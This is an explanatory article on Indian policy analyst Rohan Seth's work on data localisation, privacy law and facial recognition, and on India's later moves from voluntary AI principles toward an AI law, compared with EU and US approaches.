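# Rohan Seth on regulating data and artificial intelligence in India

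## 2018: India's first AI strategy and Seth's work on data flows

Rohan Seth is an Indian technology policy analyst who wrote about data, privacy and the state's use of technology at the Takshashila Institution, an independent Indian public policy think tank and school. He is not the Rohan Seth who co-founded the audio app Clubhouse. His known work dates from about 2018 to 2020. India then had no law specific to artificial intelligence, and officials, companies and think tanks debated the technology mainly in terms of who may collect and read the data it uses, and whether that data may leave the country.

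Seth came to the subject from general public policy. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Rohan Seth*, an undated staff biography, he was a scholar in the politics and international relations department of the University of Westminster and holds a master's degree in public policy from University College London. He led a social enterprise in Rwanda that used solar chargers to extend the country's grid. He also worked in the health and family welfare division of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, on projects about nursing education and elderly care. NITI Aayog wrote India's first AI strategy, but the biography does not connect Seth with that work. At Takshashila he managed the graduate certificate programme in technology and policy. The biography credits him as co-author of two studies, one on data localisation (a legal requirement to store or process data in the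 country where it was collected) and one on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows.

His newspaper columns are harder to identify. Four in the Takshashila Institution's archive carry his name, covering Zoom and remote work, data brokers (companies that gather and sell personal information), the social network Mastodon, and the case for Disney to buy Spotify. The archive also has three columns with no named author, on the data protection bill, facial recognition and internet shutdowns. Two of these describe the writer as a policy analyst at Takshashila, which fits Seth but could also fit a colleague.

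Seth takes no position in his signed columns on an Indian AI statute, the EU AI Act (the European Union's binding law on AI) or the government's AI programmes. Takshashila later published a discussion document on AI governance, but its positions are not Seth's. It was written by Bharath Reddy, Nitin Pai, Satya Shoova Sahu, Rijesh Panicker and Sridhar Krishna, according to CASI's researcher profile *Bharath Reddy*.

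### The 2018 strategy and the law around it

NITI Aayog advises the government and publishes strategies and discussion papers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for AI and data rules. According to the Atlantic Council (2020), MeitY was preparing guidelines for internet intermediaries in 2020, exploring rules for non-personal data and working on an overhaul of India's information technology law. A parliamentary committee was considering the privacy bill, and a separate department for industry and trade was finishing an e-commerce policy. No single office covered the whole subject, so a company building AI in India had to watch several.

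The strategy began as a discussion paper in June 2018. Manoj Kewalramani, a colleague of Seth's at the Takshashila Institution, summarised its argument that India had a significant stake in AI, needed a national strategy, and could learn from other countries' plans. Kewalramani looked to China, whose State Council had set out in July 2017 to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. NITI Aayog has described its own strategy in two compatible ways, neither of which amounts to a binding rule for companies. *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) emphasises rapid adoption and recommendations to speed it up, while a companion draft presents the strategy as a call for responsible use that would address ethical concerns.

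Officials mainly hoped AI would improve public services. Neeta Verma, who ran the government's National Informatics Centre, told a conference in December 2018 that doctors did not want to work in remote areas and that AI could help with tasks such as the early detection of diabetes. PTI's news report on the event, *Cross-border Data Flows Fundamental for AI Growth in India* (2018), says she also named agriculture, education and smart cities as fields where AI would matter.

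All of these uses need data, and India already had binding data rules, backed by penalties. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes two sectors with localisation rules in force. Telecom companies had to store and process subscriber information locally and could not send subscribers' account information abroad. Payment companies had to store all payment data in India, though they could process it elsewhere. The central bank issued the payments rule in April 2018, in what Subho Ray, a critic of localisation, called that year a terse one-page directive. Later in 2018, the draft Personal Data Protection Bill, the forerunner of today's DPDP Act, would have extended localisation from single sectors to the whole economy. Bailey and Parsheera (2019), in *Data localisation in India*, noted similar proposals for e-commerce and health.

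Burman (2019) linked this debate to AI, arguing that the rules on storing and moving data had become more important because AI could turn data into better and cheaper services, and that they were now an issue in India's trade talks with the United States as well as in domestic politics.

### Seth's localisation report and the case it had to answer

Supporters of localisation complained that Indian police waited too long for data stored abroad. If an investigator wants account records that a global messaging service keeps in the United States, India has to request them under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which one state obtains evidence for another. Participants in a discussion summarised in Carnegie Endowment's *Deconstructing Data Localization in India* (2019) noted that India had such treaties with 38 countries, and put the average wait for data at 10 months. That figure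 is their own, but even half of it would be a long time in a criminal investigation. The participants agreed that local storage would give the police much faster access.

The second argument concerned industry. The Goethe-Institut describes "data colonialism", an idea popular among Indian policymakers, as large platforms from rich countries drawing data freely from poorer ones, monopolising it, and leaving the poorer countries behind in building digital industries. The expert committee behind the 2018 bill, chaired by Justice B. N. Srikrishna, extended the argument to AI. CyberBRICS's *Unpacking policy moves for sovereign control of data in India* recounts that the committee saw value in a home-grown AI ecosystem and pointed to China and the United States as precedents.

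The Dialogue's *Data Localisation in a Globalised World* replied to both arguments. The Dialogue, a think tank founded in 2017, published the report in November 2018, while the draft bill was still out for consultation. The announcement named no authors, but the byline of Seth's Mastodon column establishes his part in the report by identifying him as co-author of a work with the same title and subtitle.

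The report begins with the value of data that crosses borders. It describes forced localisation as a form of protectionism with poor results, then examines what the Indian government wanted from it and other ways to achieve those aims, such as closer international cooperation and policies that would make India a hub for data centres. The Dialogue called this last idea "organic" data storage, meaning that companies would choose to keep data in India without being legally required to. Later chapters compare other countries and individual sectors.

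The objection was to "blanket" localisation. One can oppose a rule for the whole economy and still accept a narrow one for, say, payments. On the other side, IT for Change's *Data Localisation* finds localisation often necessary for the rule of law and for domestic industry, but it also places different kinds of data at different points between free flow and local storage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where a given kind of data belongs and who has to prove it.

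Kazim Rizvi, The Dialogue's founder, cited the think tank's localisation study in Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018), an interview on a technology vendor's site. He put the possible damage at up to 1% of GDP growth, with start-ups and small businesses worst hit. It is unclear whether he meant one percentage point of growth or a hundredth of it, which would be a much smaller loss. According to Albright Stonebridge Group's *ASG op-ed on data localization in India*, MeitY's documents maintained that nobody had presented conclusive evidence of the costs. The consultancy replied that the burden of proof lay with the policymaker, which is fair but does not provide an estimate. Later work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supports the direction of The Dialogue's claim. The OECD's *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications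 of Data Localisation Measures* finds that localisation raises operating costs, with effects on downstream users, but this general finding cannot confirm Rizvi's figure for India.

Rizvi also held that localisation would weaken the privacy and security of Indians' data. The OECD again gives some support, warning of greater exposure to fraud and cyberattack and less resilience to shocks. But large global companies also attract hackers because they keep so much data in one place. Seth made a different and, in some ways, stronger point in his column on data brokers, in the archive of the Takshashila Institution. He wrote that localisation determines only where a company stores or processes data. A broker with all its servers in India can still sell sensitive lists to careless buyers, and its location makes no difference unless the law also makes it accountable.

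The report's response to the police argument is its weakest. International cooperation is a real alternative to localisation, and an unsigned column on the Takshashila site from around the end of 2019 listed what it could have meant in practice. India could have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime that eases police access to data, or made an executive agreement under the CLOUD Act, the American law that lets approved governments request data directly from American companies. India had done neither. Both routes need the consent of other governments, whereas India's parliament can pass a localisation law alone, so a government with a 10-month queue may reasonably prefer localisation.

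Still, storing data locally may help the police less than they expect. An American company remains subject to American law even if its server is in Mumbai. And if end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading its users' messages, moving the server does not change that.

In the Carnegie study that also described the sector rules, Burman and Sharma (2021) scored several forms of localisation on two of the government's stated aims, police access and economic growth. They kept the two scores separate and declined to rank the forms overall. That seems right, since a measure that helps an investigator may well hurt an exporter, and there is no formula for how much of one aim to give up for the other.

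The Dialogue shared the aim of building domestic industry. Rizvi wanted a "Make in India" programme for AI, named after the government's manufacturing campaign, and thought that Indian developers would learn faster with open access to foreign data and expertise. The data colonialism argument also has a gap, because a foreign platform that moves its Indian records to a local data centre still owns them, and an Indian start-up gains no right to train a model on them. India would need a separate rule on data sharing to grant that right. Local storage does create demand for data centres, but so would the incentives that The Dialogue preferred.

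Policy later moved partly away from blanket localisation. Burman noted that by October 2019 the government reportedly wanted to weaken the bill's localisation provisions. Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization* reports that draft rules under the DPDP Act would let the government decide which large data handlers must keep which data only in India. ORF America's *Sovereign data strategies* calls India's newer approach more nuanced but observes that regulators continue to push for localisation. Selective rules avoid the burden of a universal mandate, but they give the executive considerable discretion.

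### The paper on AI, privacy and cross-border data

In December 2018 The Dialogue followed up with *Intersection of Artificial Intelligence with Cross-Border Data Flow and Privacy*, a working paper that it planned to finalise in January. This is probably the second study in Seth's biography, since the subject is almost word for word the same and he had just co-written the think tank's localisation report. But the PTI item names no author and the biography gives no title, so his authorship is unconfirmed. The reasoning below is The Dialogue's, mostly as Rizvi explained it to Crayon Data, and Seth might not have put it the same way.

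The first half of the argument is that AI needs data to move freely across borders. AI systems find patterns in large data sets, and a company that works in many countries needs data from all of them to get a full picture of its operations. Machine learning also requires varied data and a great deal of computing power, either of which may have to come from abroad. Rizvi's example was Watson, IBM's AI system, which would have to sift through some 20 million research papers to help diagnose rare cancers.

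The example only weakly supports the conclusion. Research papers are not Indian personal data, and a localisation law would not stop an Indian hospital from reading them. Localisation restricts what leaves India, while an Indian developer's access to foreign data depends mostly on other countries' laws. Localisation could still hurt an Indian firm if other governments retaliate, or if the firm has to send its own data to a foreign cloud for processing. A ban on transfers would badly hurt a firm that needs foreign processing, but a rule like the central bank's, which requires storage in India and permits processing abroad, would hurt it much less. The paper's argument is therefore strongest against the strictest kind of localisation.

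The second half deals with privacy. Rizvi acknowledged that the more data an AI system processes and compares, the harder it becomes to keep people anonymous. But cutting the data back can bias the results. If a developer removes race and gender from the records, for instance, an auditor may no longer be able to tell whether the system treats people differently on those grounds.

The Dialogue's answer was "privacy by design", which means building protection into a system from the start and at every stage. It begins with the consent notice. Few people read these notices, so companies should write them in plain language and offer real choices about how data is collected, shared and retained. During processing, developers can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person, or homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work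 on data without decrypting it. Rizvi also mentioned generative adversarial networks, which can produce artificial records that resemble real ones. Companies should store data only for as long as a legitimate business purpose requires. Certification schemes and privacy seals would help them show compliance.

These are sensible measures, but two of Rizvi's positions are hard to reconcile. He warned that limits on data retention would interfere with the assessment and oversight of AI, but he also wanted companies to delete data once they had no business need for it. An auditor who investigates a discriminatory loan model two years after its release may need records that the company has properly deleted. Someone has to decide whether oversight justifies keeping them, and for how long, and a company's engineers cannot settle that through design alone.

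## 2019 and 2020: The data protection bill, facial recognition and voluntary standards

Seth's newspaper columns date from 2019 and 2020, and most ran in the Deccan Chronicle, an English-language Indian daily. The Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* archive lists them under his name, including several without a byline. But it also lists under his name an article on Chinese semiconductors that he wrote with his colleague Pranay Kotasthane, so the listing alone is not enough to establish who wrote an unsigned piece. Seth signed the columns on data brokers and localisation, and the Deccan Chronicle quoted him by name on the privacy bill and anonymised data. The columns on the data regulator, facial recognition, cybersecurity, internet shutdowns, Amazon's voice assistants and the Pegasus spyware are unsigned and can safely be credited only to Takshashila.

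### The Personal Data Protection Bill

The bill reached Parliament in December 2019 and set out duties for "data fiduciaries", the companies and agencies that decide how and why to use personal data. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, a fiduciary needed a specific purpose and the person's consent, and people could correct their data or restrict its further disclosure. The state did not need consent when it provided benefits or services.

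Seth thought the bill had clear definitions and a proper focus on consent. But in his column on data brokers, in the Takshashila Institution's archive, he objected that the bill never discussed them. It had rules for breaches, which are unauthorised by definition, but brokers ordinarily sell data legally. He asked readers to imagine the release of lists of alcoholics, of people with erectile dysfunction, or of shops that sell beef, which many Hindus consider sacrilege. A broker can ask a client not to resell such a list, but has no practical way to make sure the client complies.

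He considered two remedies the future regulator could use, found fault with both, and did not choose between them. Punishing a broker after a breach would come too late to stop the data from spreading, and the threat of punishment would encourage brokers to hide the traces that led back to them. If the regulator required every broker to register, some would move abroad and keep working in India from there.

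The bill's general rules arguably already covered brokers, since a broker that decides what to do with someone's data is a fiduciary and needs consent, and Seth partly conceded this. But consent works poorly when people have never heard of the company that holds their data. The DPDP Act, which eventually replaced the bill, did not close the gap, because it excludes personal data that people have made public themselves or that a law requires someone to publish, and brokers get much of their data from public sources. Seth's worry about relocation also remains valid. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* explains that the new law would cover processing outside India only if it is done to offer goods or services in India. A broker in Singapore that profiles Indians for an American client may well not be covered.

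In remarks reproduced in the Takshashila Institution's *Rohan Seth quoted in the Deccan Chronicle*, Seth called it a debunked assumption that anonymisation is irreversible. A hacker with someone's Google Maps data and a list of their payments does not need a name to work out who they are, because data sets can be combined. This points to a weakness in the bill, which also let the government demand anonymised and other non-personal data from companies. That clause worried the industry bodies Nasscom and IAMAI, according to a press digest by CUTS, an Indian consumer policy group. In his column on Zoom, in the Takshashila Institution's archive, Seth wanted rules for non-personal data, which the DPDP Act does not cover. He meant things like company financials and most of what people discuss in office meetings. An unsigned column on Amazon's Alexa argued that more devices and more trigger words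 would lead to more accidental recordings, which would help train AI at some loss of privacy.

A new Data Protection Authority would have enforced the bill. The Takshashila Institution's unsigned *Data Protection Bill, an unfinished piece of work* doubted that the authority could be independent. The government would appoint all seven members on the recommendation of three senior civil servants: the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and for electronics and information technology. Judges and legislators would have no part in the choice. Yet the authority was supposed to audit companies, rank them publicly on compliance and act as a check on the government. The piece also objected that the bill was going to a committee dominated by the ruling party instead of Parliament's standing committee on information technology, whose chair, Shashi Tharoor, belonged to the opposition.

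*Data protection concerns* (2019), a Business Standard editorial, made the same criticism and contrasted the appointments with the Srikrishna committee's 2018 draft, which had put the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge at the head of the selection panel. Executive appointment does not by itself make a regulator useless, since the government also appoints the governor of India's central bank. But the method of appointment matters more for a data regulator because it has to police the state, which holds more data on Indians than most companies do.

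The unnamed writer praised the bill's treatment of children. Companies that handled children's data would have to verify ages, obtain a guardian's consent, and stop profiling, tracking or targeting advertisements at anyone under 18. The writer expected Facebook, which admits users from the age of 13, to resist. The writer suggested that Facebook could comply by keeping its algorithms away from users under 13, but this is a mistake, because the users affected would be those aged 13 to 17. The column also doesn't mention that a website must check everyone's age to identify minors, and may end up with identity data that it would otherwise never have held.

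Seth's main addition was a proposal that India require companies to use clear and plain language when they ask adults for consent, as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does for children. He also wanted a standard template for how and when to ask. The DPDP Act adopted much of this. It requires requests for consent to be in clear and plain language, and lets people read them in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The Act also kept 18 as the age of adulthood, whereas the GDPR lets member states allow children to consent for themselves from as young as 13.

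Seth personally criticised the bill's provisions on the state's access to data, telling the Deccan Chronicle that the bill came "very close to writing a blank cheque to the government" (Takshashila Institution, *Rohan Seth quoted in Deccan Chronicle on the Personal Data Protection Bill*). He objected to processing without consent, fairly unchecked access and too few procedural safeguards. Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2020) objected on constitutional grounds in *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019*. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only through a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. The 2018 draft had required such a law before security agencies could be exempted from its rules, but the 2019 bill let the government exempt an agency by order. Sinha and colleagues argued that an executive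 notification cannot override a fundamental right.

Other critics thought the bill regulated too much. Burman argued in March 2020 that it did not correctly address the harms people suffer when companies misuse their data, and that it expanded the state's role instead. He and Seth both worried about state power, but they disagreed about regulating companies. Seth wanted the law to cover a kind of company it had overlooked, while under Burman's approach lawmakers would first identify the harm and then ask whether a new duty would prevent it.

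### From the bill to the DPDP Act

A joint parliamentary committee reported on the bill in December 2021, and the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. The committee was less compliant than the Takshashila column had feared. It proposed 81 amendments, which the government gave as a reason for starting again. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and the government issued the detailed rules in November 2025. The rules give companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties.

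The Act keeps the government's exemptions. The government can still exempt an agency by notification on grounds such as national security or public order, and the state can still process data without consent for permits, licences, benefits and services, as PRS Legislative Research notes. An opinion piece on Magzter, a digital newsstand, attacks a schedule in the 2025 rules that permits the state to use personal data for the "performance of any function under any law". That wording requires a legal basis, but nearly everything a government department does has one. Seth's phrase "blank cheque" referred to the 2019 bill, and nothing suggests that he has commented on the Act, but it contains close equivalents of the provisions he disliked.

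The appointment process changed little despite four years of argument. The Act replaces the proposed authority with a Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints. Under the 2025 rules, the committee that recommends a chairperson consists of the same three civil servants the Takshashila writer complained about, plus two experts picked by the government. The Board is also weaker than the authority in the bill. It investigates breaches and imposes fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but the government writes the regulations. A tribunal provides a judicial check by hearing appeals against the Board's decisions.

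The DPDP Act moved away from the localisation that Seth had opposed, and it lets companies send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted. The final rules nevertheless keep the draft's selective localisation for the largest data handlers, and they let the government set conditions on giving personal data to a foreign state. In his column on localisation, in the Takshashila Institution's archive, Seth wrote that the police's real difficulty was the process for obtaining data, not its location. He noted that American law requires an independent judge to assess each request and does not allow bulk collection. He preferred a set of data-sharing agreements among several countries, which the Act does not create.

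### Facial recognition and the power of the state

In 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for a national facial recognition system. Facial recognition software converts a photograph into a numerical description of a face and searches a database for the closest matches. An unsigned column in the Takshashila Institution's archive, first published in the Deccan Chronicle, begins with the government's reasons for the system. The writer accepted that it could improve security, help prevent crime and let police forces share information. Schools might later use the same database to take attendance, and railways to check tickets.

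Seth then objected that people had not consented to the system and that it lacked a legal basis, and called it "objectively wrong" to deny them an opt-out. Consent is too strong a requirement for police work, since a suspect who could opt out of a criminal database would do so. The lack of a legal basis is a better objection, because the Supreme Court's privacy ruling requires a law for any state restriction of the right to privacy.

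The writer added that people who trusted the government of the day might not trust the next one, and that the database would outlast both. China had used AI and facial recognition to profile and suppress minorities, and nobody could guarantee that an Indian government would not do the same. A future government could also misuse tax records or the census, but a camera can identify people at a protest or outside a mosque without their knowledge.

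Seth also expected algorithms to repeat existing biases once state police forces shared the database. The Takshashila Institution's *Why we must be vigilant about mass facial surveillance*, a column the archive does not file under Seth's name, reports that several police trials had accuracy rates in the low single figures. It also cites a 2019 survey in which about half of police personnel thought that minorities and migrants were to some degree naturally prone to crime. The combination is troubling because officers are less likely to question a false match that confirms what they already believe.

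Seth also worried about leaks. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity programme, had already suffered them, and stolen facial data could not be recovered. Parsheera (2020), in *Facial recognition technologies in India*, noted that a face is easy to capture on camera and cannot be separated from its owner. Seth's demands were modest compared with the alarm he expressed in the column. He called for real public consultation and for legal checks that would make the police explain why they wanted access and show that the reason was legitimate.

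Police used facial recognition before the national system was in place. Vidushi Marda (2020), writing for Carnegie India, described newspaper reports that Delhi Police had used it in December 2019 to identify "habitual protestors" and to keep people who might shout slogans out of a rally by the prime minister. After riots in Delhi in February 2020, home minister Amit Shah told Parliament that software had identified 1,100 participants, about 300 of them from the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh. ISAS (2020), a research institute in Singapore, observed that the questions afterwards were more about the technology than about the participants from outside Delhi. Shah's number is hard to interpret without an error rate. Neither episode by itself establishes the discriminatory profiling and suppression of minorities that the column had warned of. The December screening targeted protesters, whom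 the column had not discussed, and identifying rioters is a form of crime-fighting, which the column had listed among the system's possible benefits.

The use of facial recognition has since spread. ThePrint's *Indian govt's approach to facial recognition is flawed* mentions police systems in Chennai, Punjab and Hyderabad, and argues that the software does not solve police understaffing. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* describes a command centre in Hyderabad that can process data from up to 600,000 cameras at once.

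Indian law has not kept pace with facial recognition. Jauhar and Vipra (2022) pointed out that India's evidence rules treated electronic records as substitutes for paper documents, which left the evidentiary value of an algorithm's match unclear. A 2022 act on identifying suspects and prisoners lets police take photographs and iris scans of people they arrest and keep the records for 75 years, but it does not set terms for scanning a crowd. The DPDP Act waives most of its requirements, including consent, when an agency processes data to prevent or investigate crime. Nath and Dhar point out in *An Analysis of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act* that the act also has no separate category for sensitive data, whereas the 2019 bill had one that included biometrics. Facial data therefore gets the same protection as an email address. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, finds in *Deployment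 of Facial Recognition Technology for State Surveillance and Monitoring* that no authority can restrain the state's use of facial recognition cameras.

The EU AI Act has the sort of legal checks that the column wanted. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law that allows such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each case, in advance unless it is urgent. The Act would have prohibited the screening at the prime minister's rally but might have allowed the Delhi riot searches, because it is more lenient about searches of recorded footage.

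Two more unsigned columns in the archive deal with state power over communications. In one, the writer counted more than a hundred internet shutdowns in India in 2019 and argued that the longer a shutdown lasts, the less the government wants to end it, because people in the region keep filming and more footage will appear online when access returns. The writer added that each shutdown makes the next one feel routine. Kashmir had then been offline for almost 150 days. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. In the other column, the writer explained that Pegasus, a spyware tool sold to governments, reads WhatsApp messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them, rather than breaking the encryption. The writer concluded that policy should protect Indians' communications against both domestic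 and foreign surveillance.

### Cybersecurity and voluntary standards

The column most relevant to the choice between binding law and light-touch guidelines is about cybersecurity and does not discuss AI. In the Takshashila Institution's *2020 cybersecurity policy has to enable global collaboration*, an unnamed writer reviewed the Government of India's *National cyber security policy 2013* (2013) shortly before the government was due to replace it. The 2013 policy was an umbrella framework for everyone from home users to large companies and government bodies. The writer agreed with its aims but thought it required too little of business. It used words such as "encourage", "enable" and "promote", and often referred to global standards without specifying which ones companies should adopt or by when. As a result, nobody could tell afterwards whether it had worked.

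The exception was a goal of training 500,000 cybersecurity professionals in five years. The column cites an IBM estimate that India had only about 100,000 in 2018 and needed nearly three million. IBM sells security services, so its estimate of the need should be treated with some caution, but the shortfall against the target is too large to dismiss. In an answer to Parliament posted on the website of UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, MeitY said one project had trained more than 44,000 people between 2005 and 2014. It also described capacity building as "a continuous process", which sets no target that could be missed.

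Seth wanted the next policy to name its standards, give industry a fixed time to adopt them and explain how the government would reach its targets. He also wanted it to bring India into more international arrangements, such as the Osaka Track, a data-sharing initiative from the 2019 G20 summit. A domestic privacy law would make this easier. The 2013 policy's staffing goal complicates the argument for targets, because it was that policy's most measurable promise and India still missed it by a wide margin. Numerical targets make failure visible, but someone also has to fund the work and face consequences if it falls short.

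This suggests an argument against relying on voluntary AI principles, because a government cannot tell whether companies have followed principles that name neither a standard nor a date. The inference is limited, since a voluntary code can also contain standards and deadlines, and the column does not spell out penalties. The column is also unsigned, so it cannot establish Seth's view. His signed column on brokers gives a reason for caution about binding rules, since companies may evade them by hiding evidence or leaving the country.

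India's later experience with cybersecurity supports both concerns. Officials had planned a successor to the 2013 policy, according to IISS, a London-based defence think tank. The government has since amended the rules that divide the work among ministries, and *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) examines that change. In April 2022, CERT-In, the national agency for computer emergencies, issued binding directions to companies. They had to report security incidents within six hours and keep system logs in India for 180 days, or face criminal penalties. Providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, also had to keep customers' details for five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India that summer and continued to serve Indian customers from abroad.

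## After 2020: India moves from voluntary principles towards an AI law

Between 2020 and 2025 the Indian government published several sets of principles for AI and held that existing laws could deal with most of the harm AI might cause. That position changed in October 2026, when IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India needed an AI law. He promised a consultation paper within a month, but his ministry, MeitY, had not released it by 6 December.

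### NITI Aayog's principles, 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 NITI Aayog consulted experts on draft principles for AI. The draft covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Its seven principles were safety and reliability, equality, non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. NITI Aayog drew them from the Indian constitution and international standards, and published them in a fuller paper in February 2021.

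In the draft, NITI Aayog also found that existing laws covered most of the harms but needed adapting. India had a consumer protection act, for example, but no framework for dividing responsibility among the many people whose decisions shape an AI system. Its proposals for enforcement were mild. A research institution would keep the principles up to date, each sector would have its own guidelines, and developers would work through a self-assessment guide, which included comparing error rates across groups of people.

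Writing for NITI Aayog, Satish and Syal (2021) went further in *Approach Document for India*, recommending that the government regulate AI in proportion to the harm it could do. If a system could violate fundamental rights or was very likely to cause harm, the government should consider making responsible practices mandatory. Companies could regulate themselves where the risk was low. Where the risk was unclear, regulators could watch a limited trial before deciding. Satish and Syal also wanted public bodies to require responsible practices from anyone who sold them AI, and proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology to advise regulators.

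Some of the paper's examples came from the courts. Parliament might have to amend the evidence rules to cover predictive policing algorithms. Because judges must give reasons for their decisions, a system that took over part of their work would probably have to give reasons too. The paper was not binding, but it left more room for mandatory rules than the framework that followed it.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

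MeitY published its own draft report in January 2025, written by a subcommittee of the government's AI advisory group. A summary by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), describes the draft as the conceptual foundation for the final guidelines. The draft received more than 2,500 submissions, and in July MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. Ravindran and two other members had sat on the subcommittee, so part of their job was to judge criticism of a report they had helped write.

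MeitY released the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. In them, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". They adapted their seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance by a committee of India's central bank. Most resemble the 2021 list, but "Innovation over Restraint" is new. The committee defined it as a preference for responsible innovation over caution, all other things being equal. Other things are seldom equal, so the principle offers less guidance than its name suggests, but it does put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

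The committee wanted regulators to govern the uses of AI in their own sectors rather than the technology itself. It also listed existing laws that apply to AI. A person who uses a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI) to impersonate someone may commit an offence under the Information Technology Act of 2000 or the criminal code. A company that trains a model on people's data without their consent may breach the DPDP Act.

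The list covers discrimination less fully. For a biased recruitment tool, the committee cited laws that protect people with disabilities, transgender people, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, along with a wage code that bars sex discrimination. None of these clearly protects a Muslim applicant if a private employer's software rejects him because of his name.

The committee acknowledged other gaps and called for an urgent review. It worried that AI tools for reading medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and enable unlawful sex selection. It also found the Information Technology Act out of date. The act shields online intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they do not modify it. It defines intermediaries broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but the committee doubted that the shield would cover many systems that generate content themselves.

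Beyond existing law, most of the guidelines' measures for companies are voluntary. The committee recommended that companies publish reports on the risks of their systems, set up a complaints procedure and adopt codes and standards. It suggested rewarding those that did with benefits such as government certification and access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product under supervision with some legal immunity. It otherwise relied on reputation and peer pressure. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". The committee also acknowledged this, and expected regulators to make some of the measures binding as the industry matured.

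Some of the evidence for those later rules would come from a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report failures without the threat of penalties. That should encourage reporting, but companies would still have commercial reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. If few report, the government may see little evidence of harm and wrongly conclude that voluntary measures are working.

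The committee also favoured "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software. Its main example was India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system from the financial sector that shares a person's data only when a digital token shows their consent. A similar system for training models could let auditors check whether developers had permission to use personal data. The committee conceded that privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and that checks on training data do little about harm once the model is in use.

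Three bodies would run the framework. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Sector regulators would handle enforcement.

### Deepfake rules and the promise of a law

In December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that existing laws and sector regulators were enough and that India did not yet need a single AI law. But it was already moving towards binding rules on deepfakes, and in February 2026 it amended the IT Rules, which set online platforms' duties. Platforms must now remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in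 a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The amendments also require labels on realistic synthetic content.

A three-hour deadline for removing content may matter a great deal to a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video. It also leaves a platform little time to question an order to remove, say, a satirical video of a minister. A platform that could lose its legal immunity by refusing will usually delete the video.

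Vaishnaw announced the wider change on 8 October 2026, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's annual development report. He said the time had come for a regulatory framework and that he would ask MeitY for a consultation paper focused on safety. The New Indian Express reported that the consultation paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills. But he added, in line with the 2025 guidelines, that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry had to take primary responsibility.

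He was more explicit on 23 October, saying the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating such systems. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not say what had prompted the change or give any draft obligations for banking, insurance or the other sectors he mentioned.

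The ministry did not publish the paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent progress in AI. This is a plausible reason to rewrite a safety paper, and it might mean that MeitY is now considering rules for the most capable models as well as for deepfakes and other uses. The minister has committed to a law, but the ministry has not yet published a proposal.

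### European and American models

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and uses the rating to treat them badly in unrelated situations. High-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and much police work, are legal, but providers must assess the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, and most other uses carry almost no obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limits are €15 million or 3%.

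The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. India could expect the same difficulty if it legislated before it had its own standards.

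The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies on existing statutes, voluntary standards and state legislation. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

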